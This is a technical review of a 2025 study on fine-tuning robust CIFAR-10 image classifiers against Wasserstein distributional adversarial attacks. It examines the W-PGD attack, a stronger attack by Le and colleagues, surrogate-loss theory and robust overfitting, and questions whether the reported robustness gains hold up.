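### The W-PGD attack

Their attack is called W-PGD, for Wasserstein projected gradient descent. Against the W2 threat model with l∞ distances inside each image, it repeats this step:

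$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}_\delta\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x J(x^t,y))\,\frac{\|\nabla_x J(x^t,y)\|_1}{\Upsilon}\Big)$$

W-PGD differs from ordinary PGD only in the fraction at the end of the formula. PGD moves every image by α at each step, while W-PGD moves an image twice as far as another if it is twice as steep. When p is ∞, the fraction equals 1 and the formula is the same as PGD's.

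PGD's projection step clips each pixel value separately, so changes to one image don't affect the others. W-PGD's projection step computes the root-mean-square change across all the images and, if that exceeds the budget, shrinks every image's total change by the same factor. For example, if the root-mean-square change is 10 and the budget is 8, every change shrinks to 80% of its size. This may move an image that had only just crossed the decision boundary back to the correct side.

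Finding the optimal transport plan takes a lot of computation, so Bai and colleagues always pair each image with its own altered copy. The distance computed this way is never less than the true Wasserstein distance, so the attack stays within its limit, though it may not reach it.

For the loss J, they use the version of the ratio loss that worked best in their 2023 tests, which is zero for images the network already misclassifies. Its full name is the rectified difference of logits ratio, or ReDLR. Let z be the network's raw outputs, sorted from largest to smallest as z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on, and let z_y be the output for the correct label. Then

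$$\mathrm{ReDLR}(z,y) = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{z_y - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} & \text{if the network is right,}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

If the correct class scores 6 and the next two classes score 4 and 1, the loss is −2/5. The loss rises towards 0 as the highest wrong score approaches the correct class's score, and stays at 0 once the wrong score is higher. The gradient is then zero, so the image's steepness is zero and the image stops moving.

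In the example with four images, suppose the network already misclassifies the steepest one. That image's steepness under ReDLR is then 0 instead of 5, and Υ falls from 3 to about 1.66. The attacker moves the remaining images by 4.8, 4.8 and 14.5, instead of 2.7, 2.7 and 8. This reallocation is why the attack worked so much better with ReDLR than with the unrectified ratio loss in the 2023 tests.

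### From an attack to a training method

The 2023 paper sketched two ways to train with these tools but tested neither. One adds δΥ to the ordinary loss as a penalty, so that the network learns to be less steep. The other shifts the training images by one step of the attack, then trains on them as usual.

In 2025, Bai and colleagues built on TRADES instead. The distributional version keeps both terms of the loss but changes the limit on the attacker:

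$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big] + \beta \sup_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x'))\big]$$

Here π ranges over all ways of moving the images x to altered images x′ with a root-mean-square distance of at most δ. The weight β stays at 6.

The W2 limit is hard to apply during training because it covers the whole dataset, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights after each small batch of images. An attacker with a single limit for 40,000 images would perturb some batches more than others. Giving every batch the same limit would remove some of the freedom that distinguishes a W2 attacker from a pointwise one.

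Bai and colleagues therefore assign a budget to each batch. The first-order formula indicates how large it ought to be. If Υ_B is the root-mean-square steepness within batch B, the moves mᵢ = δgᵢ/Υ inside that batch have a root mean square of

$$\delta_B = \delta\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon}$$

If the four example images are split into a gentle batch (1 and 1) and a steep one (3 and 5), the gentle batch should receive a budget of 2.7 and the steep batch 11.0. With a flat budget of 8 for each batch, the attacker would waste effort on the gentle pair and move the steepest image by 9.7 instead of 13.3.

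Υ changes whenever the weights do, and recomputing it over the whole training set after every batch would be far too slow. The 2023 sketches instead used the value from the end of the previous epoch.

### The five networks and how they were trained further

All five networks were already robust before fine-tuning. The TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues and a network by Chen and Lee were trained without extra images. A 2020 network by Gowal and colleagues was trained with additional real photographs. The last two, by Cui and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, were trained with millions of generated images.

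Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 40,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and used the other 10,000 for validation, to check progress during training. They trained for at most 20 epochs with plain SGD.

They fine-tuned in two ways:

- Last-layer fine-tuning resets the final layer at random and trains only that layer. In a network of the size that Wang and colleagues used, this is about 6,400 weights out of 36 million. Everything the network has learned about extracting features from a picture stays as it was.
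- Whole-network fine-tuning adds a little noise to the weights and then trains all the layers.

From each run, the researchers kept the epoch with the highest W2 accuracy on the validation images. They did not consider pointwise accuracy, so they could have chosen an epoch that gained a little W2 accuracy and lost a lot of pointwise accuracy. Most of the validation images had almost certainly also been used in pre-training, which makes accuracy on them a less reliable guide to accuracy on the test set.

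### Gains for two networks, losses for three

W2 accuracy on the test images rose for all five networks at their best settings. Pointwise accuracy rose for the two networks trained without extra data. One of these, the TRADES network, went from 57.05% to 60.00% under twenty-step PGD. Pointwise accuracy fell for the other three networks. Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on clean images.

The table gives the change in pointwise accuracy, in percentage points. The first results column uses each network's best setting. The other two each use one setting for all networks, so that the networks can be compared directly, and both set η, another parameter of the algorithm, to 1. Bai and colleagues list results for individual settings for every network except Chen and Lee's.

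| Network | Extra images in pre-training | Best setting | Whole network, learning rate 0.01 | Last layer, learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | none | +2.95 | +2.9 | −2.8 |
| Chen and Lee | none | +1.98 | – | – |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | real photographs | −3.05 | −3.1 | −1.6 |
| Cui and colleagues | generated | −2.21 | −4.3 | −2.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | generated | −1.43 | −10.2 | −1.4 |

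At the best settings, the network whose extra images were real had the largest loss, so generated images are not necessary for the loss to occur. With only one such network, it is impossible to tell whether real extra images lead to a larger or smaller loss than generated ones.

The best-setting column is also a poor way to rank the networks, because it seems to mix the two kinds of fine-tuning. The figures for the Zhang and Gowal networks match their whole-network results to within rounding, while those for the Cui and Wang networks match their last-layer results. When Bai and colleagues retrained all the layers at a learning rate of 0.01, the Wang network was by far the most fragile of the three, losing 10.2 points against 3.1 for the Gowal network, but the best-setting column alone could make it look the least fragile.

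The link between extra data and lost robustness is clearest with whole-network fine-tuning. The one network in that column trained without extra images gained almost three points, while all three trained with extra images lost robustness. But the four networks also differ in their training losses, clean accuracy and initial robustness, so this association can't isolate the effect of the extra data.

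The association disappears in the last-layer column. All four networks lost between 1.4 and 2.8 points, and the TRADES network, which had been trained without extra images, lost the most. Replacing a trained final layer with a new one learned from 40,000 photographs may be enough to cause a loss of this size. If so, the losses at the best settings for the Cui and Wang networks provide little evidence about generated data in particular.

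### How much depends on the settings

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. When Bai and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.1 in whole-network fine-tuning, the pointwise accuracy of the resulting Cui and Wang networks was between 31% and 36%. The original Wang network had scored 67.31% under AutoAttack, a harsher test than PGD. The fine-tuned networks were less robust than the one Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, which scored 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

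The same Wang network, fine-tuned on the same photographs, could lose 1.4 points, 10.2 points or about half of its robust accuracy. That spread is much wider than the differences between networks at their best settings. The size of the loss depends on the whole fine-tuning procedure, and the range of 1.4 to 3.1 points describes only the procedures that did best in this experiment.

At a gentler setting, the Cui network lost only 0.66 points of pointwise accuracy, a net 66 of the 10,000 test images, and still gained 4.30 points of W2 accuracy. Its pointwise loss at the best setting was more than three times as large. A developer who cared about both measures would probably have chosen the gentler setting and reported a gain in W2 accuracy with little loss of pointwise accuracy.

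The W2 gains are only as reliable as W-PGD is at finding the worst distribution. A stronger attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) cut the W2 accuracy of the original Cui network from 50.96% to 35.17%, and that of the original Wang network from 52.34% to 34.73%.

### What the paper claims

According to the abstract, the extra training makes networks more resistant to distributional attacks "while maintaining original levels of pointwise robustness", even in networks that were among the best to begin with. In the Zhang network and the Chen and Lee network, pointwise robustness if anything rose. The claim is wrong for the Gowal, Cui and Wang networks at the best settings, where pointwise robustness fell, although the Cui network came close to keeping its original level at its gentler setting.

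The abstract describes improvements as "less marked" for models pre-trained on "huge synthetic datasets of 20-100M images". Readers would take this to mean smaller gains, but pointwise robustness fell. The word "synthetic" also doesn't fit the Gowal network, whose extra images were real. The paper's limitations section does acknowledge the drop in pointwise robustness, and proposes training from scratch with a combined objective that has separate penalties for pointwise and distributional attacks.

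The limitations section summarizes the results better than the abstract does. The abstract's claim holds for networks trained only on the original photographs, but for the other networks it would need a condition on how gently the developer fine-tunes.

Bai and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 13 February 2025, and there is no sign of a revised version. In March 2026, Jiang's homepage listed the 2023 NeurIPS paper but not the 2025 one, which is weak evidence because the homepage lists only selected publications. Guangyi He, another of the four authors, later co-wrote *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025), which applies W-PGD to neural networks that manage financial risk rather than to image classifiers.

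## Did distributional robustness really rise while pointwise robustness fell?

The fall in pointwise robustness is probably real, although a stronger attack might change its size by a point or so. The rise in distributional (W2) robustness is unconfirmed. Bai and colleagues measured it with an attack that greatly overestimates W2 accuracy, and nobody appears to have retested the fine-tuned networks with a better one.

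Distributional and pointwise robustness can move in opposite directions, as the four-image example showed. A slightly larger example also shows how a weak W2 attack produces a misleading number.

### Ten images and a budget of 640

Distances to the decision boundary are again in units of 1/255. The pointwise attacker can move each image by up to 8. The W2 attacker can move images by different distances, as long as the squared distances add up to at most 10 × 8² = 640.

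| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to the boundary | three already wrong, seven at 9 | four at 4, six at 16 |
| Pointwise accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Squared change needed to fool every image | 567 | 1,600 |
| W2 accuracy | 0% | 37.5% |

Model A's seven correct images all lie just outside the pointwise limit, so the pointwise attacker cannot fool any of them. The W2 attacker can fool all seven, using 7 × 81 = 567 of its budget of 640. On Model B, the W2 attacker uses 4 × 16 = 64 to fool the four near images and has 576 left. Each far image uses 256, so the remainder is enough to fool two of them and move a quarter of a third image's probability, for a total of 2.25.

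Model B classifies every unaltered image correctly, whereas Bai and colleagues' fine-tuned networks lost clean accuracy. The example doesn't depend on that difference. If Model B got its four near images wrong from the start, its pointwise accuracy would still be 60%. The W2 attacker could then use all 640 on the far images and fool the model on 2.5 of them, leaving it with 35% accuracy.

*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* gives the general rule. Let dᵢ be the distance from image i to the nearest misclassified point, and let vᵢ be the probability that the attacker moves there. With N images and budget ε, the worst-case W2 error is

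$$\max_{v}\ \sum_i v_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le v_i\le \tfrac1N,\qquad \sum_i v_i\,d_i^2\le\varepsilon^2$$

Mathematicians call this a fractional knapsack problem. The best solution is to fool the nearest images first and continue until the budget runs out.

The rule also shows how differently the two measures treat the same change. If an image moves from distance 9 to distance 7, the pointwise measure counts one fewer robust image, but the W2 attacker needs only 81 − 49 = 32 fewer units to fool it. If another image moves from 9 to 16, the pointwise measure doesn't change, but the W2 attacker needs 175 more units to fool that image.

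### Why the attack's loss function matters so much

A real attacker doesn't know the distances. W-PGD, the attack Bai and colleagues used, follows the gradient of a loss function instead, and the choice of loss can change the result by more than 30 points.

In the 2023 tests by Bai and colleagues, mean W2 accuracy was 79.00% with the ratio loss but 45.46% with the rectified version, ReDLR. When they measured the distance between images with the l2 norm, which adds up squared pixel changes, accuracy was 78.69% with the ratio loss and 61.69% with ReDLR.

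Cross-entropy and the unrectified ratio loss do worse because they can still be increased by perturbing images that the network already misclassifies. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit has a magnitude of one minus that class's probability. This is 0.01 for an image whose correct class gets 99% and 0.95, or 95 times as steep, for one whose correct class gets only 5%. W-PGD moves images in proportion to this steepness, so it can use most of its budget on images that are already misclassified. A pointwise attack also keeps perturbing those images, but this doesn't weaken it, because each image has a separate budget that can't be transferred to another.

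ReDLR removes this waste, but the attack can still use budget on images that it moves towards the boundary but not across it. Suppose W-PGD has fooled Model B's four near images, and the six far ones are equally steep. It splits the remaining 576 evenly, so each image gets 96 and moves by √96 = 9.8. None of them moves the 16 needed to cross the boundary, so the measured W2 accuracy is 60%, although the true figure is 37.5%.

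### A stronger attack

Le and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2025 and in revised form in 2026, designed an attack that estimates the distances directly. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. For each correctly classified image, take the three wrong labels with the highest scores.
2. For each of these labels, move the image in steps of 2/255 in the direction that most raises the label's score relative to the correct one. Stop when the network makes a mistake, or after 16 steps.
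3. If the network made a mistake, halve the interval between the last correct point and the first wrong one eight times. This locates the crossing to within about 0.01 units of 1/255. Keep the nearest crossing found for any of the three labels.
4. Use a linear program to decide which images to move, so that the error is as large as the budget allows. With one crossing per image, this is the knapsack problem above.

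The halving step matters because an attack often overshoots the boundary. If an attacker pushes Model B's four near images to distance 8 when 4 would do, those images use 256 of the budget instead of 64. The remaining 384 is enough for only 1.5 far images, so measured accuracy is 45% instead of 37.5%. Le and colleagues also added the halving step to four existing attacks. It lowered mean accuracy under thresholds on the average change by 3 to 20 points, depending on the attack and dataset.

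This attack cut the W2 accuracy of the original Cui and Wang networks to about 35%. Most of the improvement over W-PGD came from using the budget better. When Le and colleagues kept W-PGD as the search method, but also ran it at four times the budget, refined its results and allocated the probability with the linear program, accuracy fell to 39.06% and 39.26%. Their own search lowered it by another four or five points.

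Even these figures are upper bounds, because following three labels along the gradient may miss a nearer mistake.

The result for the Cui network also shows that many images lie close to the pointwise limit. The attack reduced accuracy from 92.16% on clean images to 35.17%, so it moved about 57% of the test set across the boundary. The mean squared change over the whole test set was at most 64, so the root-mean-square change among the images that crossed was at most √(64/0.57) ≈ 10.6. Small shifts in the boundary could therefore noticeably raise or lower pointwise accuracy.

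### Would the W2 gains survive a retest?

Measured with W-PGD, fine-tuning raised W2 accuracy by 4.86 points for the Cui network and 3.79 for the Wang network. The stronger attack gave accuracies 16 to 18 points lower for the original networks. An error of that size would cancel out of the difference if it were the same before and after fine-tuning. The other networks that Le and colleagues tested, including one by Xu and colleagues and small ones by Sehwag and colleagues and by Wong and colleagues, give some idea of how much the error varies.

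| Network | W2 accuracy, W-PGD | W2 accuracy, stronger attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, 94 layers | 58.72% | 42.57% | 16.15 |
| Bartoldson, 82 layers | 56.80% | 39.47% | 17.33 |
| Wang, 70 layers | 55.57% | 38.32% | 17.25 |
| Wang, 28 layers | 52.34% | 34.73% | 17.61 |
| Cui, 28 layers | 50.96% | 35.17% | 15.79 |
| Xu, 28 layers | 52.38% | 40.76% | 11.62 |
| Rebuffi, 18 layers | 44.26% | 25.96% | 18.30 |
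| Sehwag, 18 layers | 46.71% | 25.19% | 21.52 |
| Wong, 18 layers | 37.87% | 13.00% | 24.87 |

Among the large networks in the first five rows, the difference varies by less than two points, which is smaller than either gain. This is encouraging for Bai and colleagues, because most of the improvement would remain if the fine-tuned Cui and Wang networks behaved the same way. It is reasonable to expect them to resemble the original networks, since fine-tuning at the best settings changed only their last layers.

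A difference of four or five points under W-PGD can be largely an artefact of the attack. The Xu network and the smaller Wang network have almost identical W2 accuracy under W-PGD, at 52.38% and 52.34%, but they are six points apart under the stronger attack. W-PGD also ranks the smaller Wang network above the Cui network, and the stronger attack reverses that order.

The gains would disappear completely only if W-PGD overestimated the distributional robustness of the fine-tuned networks by more than it did that of the originals. Against Bai and colleagues' own baselines, the overestimate would have to grow from 18.0 to 22.9 points for the Cui network and from 17.4 to 21.2 points for the Wang network. The table contains two differences above 21 points, though both are for much smaller networks.

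One reason to suspect some growth is that Bai and colleagues trained against a batch-by-batch version of W-PGD, chose the best epoch with W-PGD, and then reported the result under W-PGD. A network can learn to resist one method of searching for errors while the errors stay about as close as before. Adversarial training always carries this risk, so researchers normally test a network with attacks that weren't used to train it.

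The evidence for a gain is weakest for the 2020 Gowal network. Its W2 accuracy under 20-step W-PGD rose by only 1.15 points, from 50.99% to 52.14%. In 2023, Bai and colleagues measured the original network with 50-step W-PGD and obtained 48.51%. The two measurements of the original network differ by 2.48 points, more than twice the reported gain.

Le and colleagues tested only networks from RobustBench and did not test the fine-tuned ones, so the W2 gains have been neither confirmed nor refuted. Anyone who has the fine-tuned weights could run the test quickly, since the new attack took 13 minutes on the original Cui network and 14 on the smaller Wang network, using a single H100 graphics processor.

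### Does a better training loss guarantee better accuracy?

Fine-tuning against a W2 attacker doesn't guarantee that W2 accuracy will rise, because the procedure doesn't directly minimise the number of errors. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) explains that the derivative of the error count is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Developers instead minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Bai and colleagues used cross-entropy to update the weights.

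Le and colleagues proved how restrictive a loss must be for the substitution to be fully safe. Suppose that, for every dataset, every budget and every pair of classifiers, the classifier with the lower worst-case loss must also have the lower worst-case error. This holds only if the loss has the form

$$\ell = b_y + a\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer is wrong}],\qquad a>0$$

where the constant b may depend on the correct label y. All correct answers for a label must therefore receive the same loss, however confident they are. Cross-entropy breaks this condition, because it keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in a correct answer. The theorem covers every Wasserstein distance from p = 1 to p = ∞, so it applies to pointwise training as well.

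A second theorem shows how badly the two rankings can disagree. For cross-entropy and several other common losses, a classifier with a worst-case error close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than a classifier that makes no errors at all. A simple case needs only ten classes, a set of cat pictures and two classifiers that ignore the picture:

| | Probability of "cat" | Highest other probability | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
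|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 0.71 |
| Classifier 2 | 11% | 9.9% | 100% | 2.21 |

Neither classifier's output depends on the image, so no attack can change these figures. Classifier 1 is always wrong, but its loss is less than a third of the other classifier's.

Nobody would train such classifiers, and the theorems show only that reversals are possible. But Le and colleagues found a reversal among trained networks on the real CIFAR-10 test set. One of the eight networks they compared with a reference network had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the reference.

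Training for longer, or with a better optimiser, would not necessarily solve the problem. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, explains that with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a classifier's robust error may not approach its minimum even as its worst-case loss does. Frank shows that, under reasonable assumptions about the data, the robust error is guaranteed to do so exactly when the best possible robust classifier is unique in a certain sense.

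None of this invalidates the reported W2 figures, which are accuracies, not losses, but it does mean that a lower training loss can't replace the missing retest. W-PGD is weak partly because ReDLR is also only a surrogate for accuracy. An attack can raise ReDLR on thousands of images by moving them closer to the decision boundary without changing any predictions.

### How large was the pointwise loss?

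Bai and colleagues measured pointwise robustness with twenty-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which also overestimates accuracy, though by far less. The table compares the PGD results with the strongest attack result available for each original network, which comes from AutoAttack for three networks and the minimum-margin attack for the Cui network. The minimum-margin attack directly targets the gap between the correct label's score and the other labels' scores.

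| Original network | Twenty-step PGD | Stronger attack | Overestimate | Change after fine-tuning, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57.05% | 53.08% | 3.97 | +2.95 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 66.44% | 62.80% | 3.64 | −3.05 |
| Cui and colleagues | 70.92% | 67.84% | 3.08 | −2.21 |
| Wang and colleagues | 70.62% | 67.31% | 3.31 | −1.43 |

PGD's overestimates are about as large as the losses, but they vary by less than a point between networks trained quite differently. If its overestimates for the fine-tuned networks are within the same range, the true losses are between 1.2 and 3.4 points. The losses would disappear only if the overestimate fell to 1.9 points for the fine-tuned Wang network, 0.9 for the Cui network and 0.6 for the Gowal network, which would make PGD almost exact on the last two.

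PGD plausibly overestimates the networks' robustness less after fine-tuning than before, which would make the measured drops in robustness somewhat too large. On the original Cui network, a better version of PGD still gave 70.54% with the cross-entropy loss, but 68.66% with the ratio loss. Most of the overestimate therefore comes from the choice of loss, and extra steps would do little to reduce it. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned on images altered to raise a version of the ratio loss, which may have made the networks relatively harder to fool with attacks that use that loss. Running AutoAttack on the fine-tuned networks would show whether PGD's overestimate shrank.

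The losses look much smaller when robustness is measured as robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, as Bai and colleagues proposed in a 2023 paper. This ratio is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. It fell from 74.3% to 73.8% for the Gowal network and from 76.4% to 75.7% for the Wang network. For the Cui network it rose from 77.0% to 77.3%, because clean accuracy fell by 3.28 points, more than pointwise accuracy did.

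The ratio is useful for understanding the loss because it suggests that much of the decline accompanied ordinary mistakes on unaltered images. But it is a poor measure of whether the network got worse, because a classifier can improve its ratio by misclassifying images that an attacker would have fooled it on anyway. By the usual definition, all three networks became less robust.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

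The 10,000 test photographs are a sample, and another 10,000 would give slightly different accuracies. For an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0046$$

or 0.46 percentage points. The difference between two such figures, from separate test sets, would have a standard error of about 0.65 points. By that standard, the Wang network's loss of 1.43 points is 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive, and the Cui network's loss of 2.21 points is 3.4, which is hard to attribute to chance.

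This calculation overstates the uncertainty, because Bai and colleagues tested the networks on the same images before and after fine-tuning. Only images on which one version was robust and the other was not add to the uncertainty about the difference. If the Wang network lost 443 robust images and gained 300, for a net loss of 143, the standard error of the difference would be about √743 / 10,000, or 0.27 points, and the loss would be more than five standard errors. A paired error of 0.65 points would require about 4,200 of the 10,000 images to change outcome, which is very unlikely after a change to the last layer alone. Bai and colleagues report only the totals, so readers cannot calculate the actual paired error from their paper.

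Sampling error also doesn't include random variation between training runs. Each run starts from a random last layer or randomly perturbed weights and processes the photographs in random batches. Bai and colleagues report one run per setting and no error bars.

Bai and colleagues tried eight settings for each network, which partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs because it shows whether a result depends on a lucky choice of setting. For the Gowal, Cui and Wang networks, pointwise accuracy fell in all 24 runs, by at least 0.66 points.

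Even when measured with W-PGD, W2 accuracy rose in only 10 of those 24 runs. It rose in all eight runs that retrained just the last layer of the Cui and Wang networks, by between 1.55 and 4.86 points. For the Gowal network, it rose at only one of eight settings, by 1.15 points. That gain may be due to chance, because it is the best of eight results and is only about 1.6 standard errors by the unpaired calculation. The calculation is rough for W2 accuracy, because the images share one budget and their outcomes are therefore not independent.

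## Why would more training on a small dataset cost pointwise robustness?

Bai and colleagues attribute the losses to the data. The three networks that lost pointwise robustness were pre-trained on huge additional datasets, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 photographs alone. But fine-tuning also changed the training objective and disturbed the weights, and those three networks started with more robustness to lose. Each of these factors could lower pointwise accuracy and would produce a somewhat different pattern across the five networks.

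The pattern is clearest in whole-network fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 with η = 1. Bai and colleagues call this the best setting for the Chen and Lee network too, so all five results are comparable.

| Network | Extra images | AutoAttack accuracy before fine-tuning | Change in pointwise accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | none | 53.08% | +2.9 |
| Chen and Lee | none | 57.30% | +2.0 |
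| Gowal, 2020 | real | 62.80% | −3.1 |
| Wang | generated | 67.31% | −10.2 |
| Cui | generated | 67.73% | −4.3 |

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a network can usually go over the same images for a very long time without getting worse at classifying new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that prolonged adversarial training can make a network less robust on new images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, cutting the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the robust loss on training images kept decreasing. With TRADES, robust test accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

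Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 models and found the same decline on three other image datasets. Smoother learning-rate schedules and larger networks did not prevent it. The best simple remedy was early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that is most robust on held-out images.

One of the experiments closely resembles fine-tuning. Rice and colleagues took robust ImageNet networks that another team had released and continued training them with the same settings. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. The data and objective had not changed, so extra training alone can greatly reduce robustness.

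Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares each network's most robust checkpoint with its last one. When test images lost robustness between the two checkpoints, the network generally still classified the unattacked versions correctly. The paper's explanation is that the network keeps the useful features it has learned but also memorises noise in the training images, which an attacker can exploit.

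A more mathematical explanation, by Xiao and colleagues, appears in *PRBench* (2025). Adversarial training minimises a worst-case loss, and a tiny change in the weights can switch which attack is the worst. The gradient can then jump. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂, the theory assumes only that

$$\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\| \le c\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + \kappa$$

For a smooth loss, κ is zero. When κ is positive, the bound on the gap between training and test performance has an extra term proportional to κ. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further explanations, based on how much data robust learning needs and how complex a robust classifier has to be. Several of these could be true at once.

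Overfitting also depends on the size of the attack. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), it is much milder when the training budget is 2/255 than when it is 8/255. A W2 attacker moves some images by well over 8/255, which might make overfitting on those images worse, although nobody seems to have checked.

This could account for some of the losses in the five-network experiment. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points over roughly 100 epochs, an average of 1.6 points per 20 epochs. That average is close to the losses at the best fine-tuning settings but far below the 10.2 points that the Wang network lost.

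The Zhang network does not fit this explanation. Rice and colleagues found that its published robustness depended on stopping soon after the first learning-rate cut. Further training on the same photographs should therefore have made it worse, but it gained 2.9 points. The Chen and Lee network also gained, so 20 more epochs on CIFAR-10 do not always cause robust overfitting.

The choice of losses may have helped limit robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that robust overfitting disappears when the attacker and the network optimise different losses, with the attacker targeting the margin between the correct score and the wrong ones. Bai and colleagues' method similarly uses ReDLR for the attack and cross-entropy to train the weights.

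### Training without the extra images

Extra images suppress robust overfitting. In 400-epoch runs, Wang and colleagues compared AutoAttack accuracy at the best epoch with accuracy at the last:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
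| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |

Rebuffi and colleagues found that overfitting also disappeared completely when they added 500,000 real photographs from Tiny Images. Using the same pictures, Rice and colleagues no longer saw the steady decline in robust accuracy, though it still varied a lot from epoch to epoch.

The Gowal, Cui and Wang networks were therefore pre-trained with little or no overfitting, thanks to synthetic images that fine-tuning then removed. Those images had helped to determine where the decision boundary lay between the original photographs. Without them, the boundary can shift in those gaps with little effect on the training loss, so updates that improve the fit to 40,000 photographs may move the boundary closer to other images.

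If this explanation is right, fine-tuning should reduce robustness in networks that were trained with extra data and have little effect on the others, whose training data stay almost the same. The whole-network results fit this prediction well. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, also found that when networks were trained from scratch, raising the share of original photographs gradually lowered robust accuracy to the level reached without extra data.

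The two groups differ in depth and training recipe as well as extra data. The three networks that lost robustness all have 28 layers, and the two that gained it have 34. The three also share a training recipe, which includes a smooth activation function called Swish and a technique called weight averaging. Five networks are not enough to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the recipe.

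Repeating the fine-tuning with the extra images left in the batches would provide a useful comparison, which is currently missing. Measuring robust accuracy on the 40,000 fine-tuning photographs would also help distinguish overfitting from general damage to the weights. Overfitting would raise accuracy on those photographs while test accuracy fell, whereas general damage would lower both.

### Training against a different attacker

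Bai and colleagues replaced the pointwise attacker in TRADES with a W2 attacker, which moves images by different amounts. In the earlier example with a budget of 8, the two images whose loss rose most gently moved by only 2.7. Training then discourages changes in the network's output over that short distance but does little to discourage them beyond it. If one of these images lies 9 units from the boundary, the boundary could move to within 8 units of it with almost no increase in the training loss, and the image would no longer be pointwise robust.

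The W2 attacker also tends to make larger changes to images far from the boundary. *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* argues that such images matter less to pointwise robustness and that training on them gives worse results. Resources used on them may improve W2 accuracy without helping an image near the limit of 8.

The attacker's loss function also changed, and this may matter more than the uneven distances. Gowal and colleagues ran ordinary pointwise TRADES but had the attacker maximise the margin loss, the highest wrong score minus the correct one, instead of the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence. Robust accuracy fell from 51.91% to 51.28% without extra data, and from 59.45% to 57.82% with 500,000 extra photographs. Their baseline varied by about 0.25 points over ten runs, so the second drop is unlikely to be noise. ReDLR is also based on this margin, and a similar drop of one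 or two points, larger for networks with extra data, would account for much of the robustness lost at the best settings.

By contrast, the average distance probably matters little. When Gowal and colleagues raised the perturbation budget in standard adversarial training from 8/255 to 9.6/255, accuracy at 8/255 rose by 1.0 point without extra data and 0.4 points with it. That increase was uniform, so it only roughly indicates what an uneven one would do.

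The results are hard to explain as a simple trade of pointwise robustness for distributional robustness under the new objective, because every network should then have lost the former and gained the latter. The Zhang network and the Chen and Lee network gained both. In 12 whole-network runs on the other three networks, W2 accuracy rose in only two, and both measures fell in the other ten.

The W2 objective could still contribute to the loss of pointwise robustness. One could measure how much by fine-tuning the same networks on the same photographs with ordinary pointwise TRADES. If the networks lost just as much robustness, the W2 objective would not be the cause.

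### Damage from the fine-tuning procedure

Bai and colleagues reset the final layer or added noise to the weights to limit overfitting, but this may have reduced robustness too.

The best evidence comes from last-layer fine-tuning of the Zhang network, which was pre-trained without extra images and whose features stayed frozen during fine-tuning. Its pointwise accuracy fell from 57.05% to between 52.78% and 54.25% in all four runs. At three of the four settings, it lost more than any network pre-trained with extra data, and at the fourth it lost almost the same amount as the Gowal network. Missing data alone therefore can't explain the Cui and Wang networks' headline losses, which also come from last-layer fine-tuning.

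The new final layer may have had too little training. With 40,000 photographs in batches of 512, 20 epochs amount to about 1,600 updates, while the final layer of the original Wang network had received nearly 59,000. For the Zhang and Gowal networks, a learning rate of 0.1 gave higher pointwise accuracy than 0.01, as one would expect if the layer was undertrained. The Cui network did better at the lower rate, so undertraining can't be the whole explanation.

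Fine-tuning the whole network at a learning rate of 0.1 reduced the Cui and Wang networks' accuracy on clean images from about 92% to between 58% and 66%. This failure differs from robust overfitting, in which clean accuracy falls much less: in Wang and colleagues' run without generated images, robust accuracy fell by nine points but clean accuracy by only two. Fine-tuning must have destroyed much of what the networks had learned.

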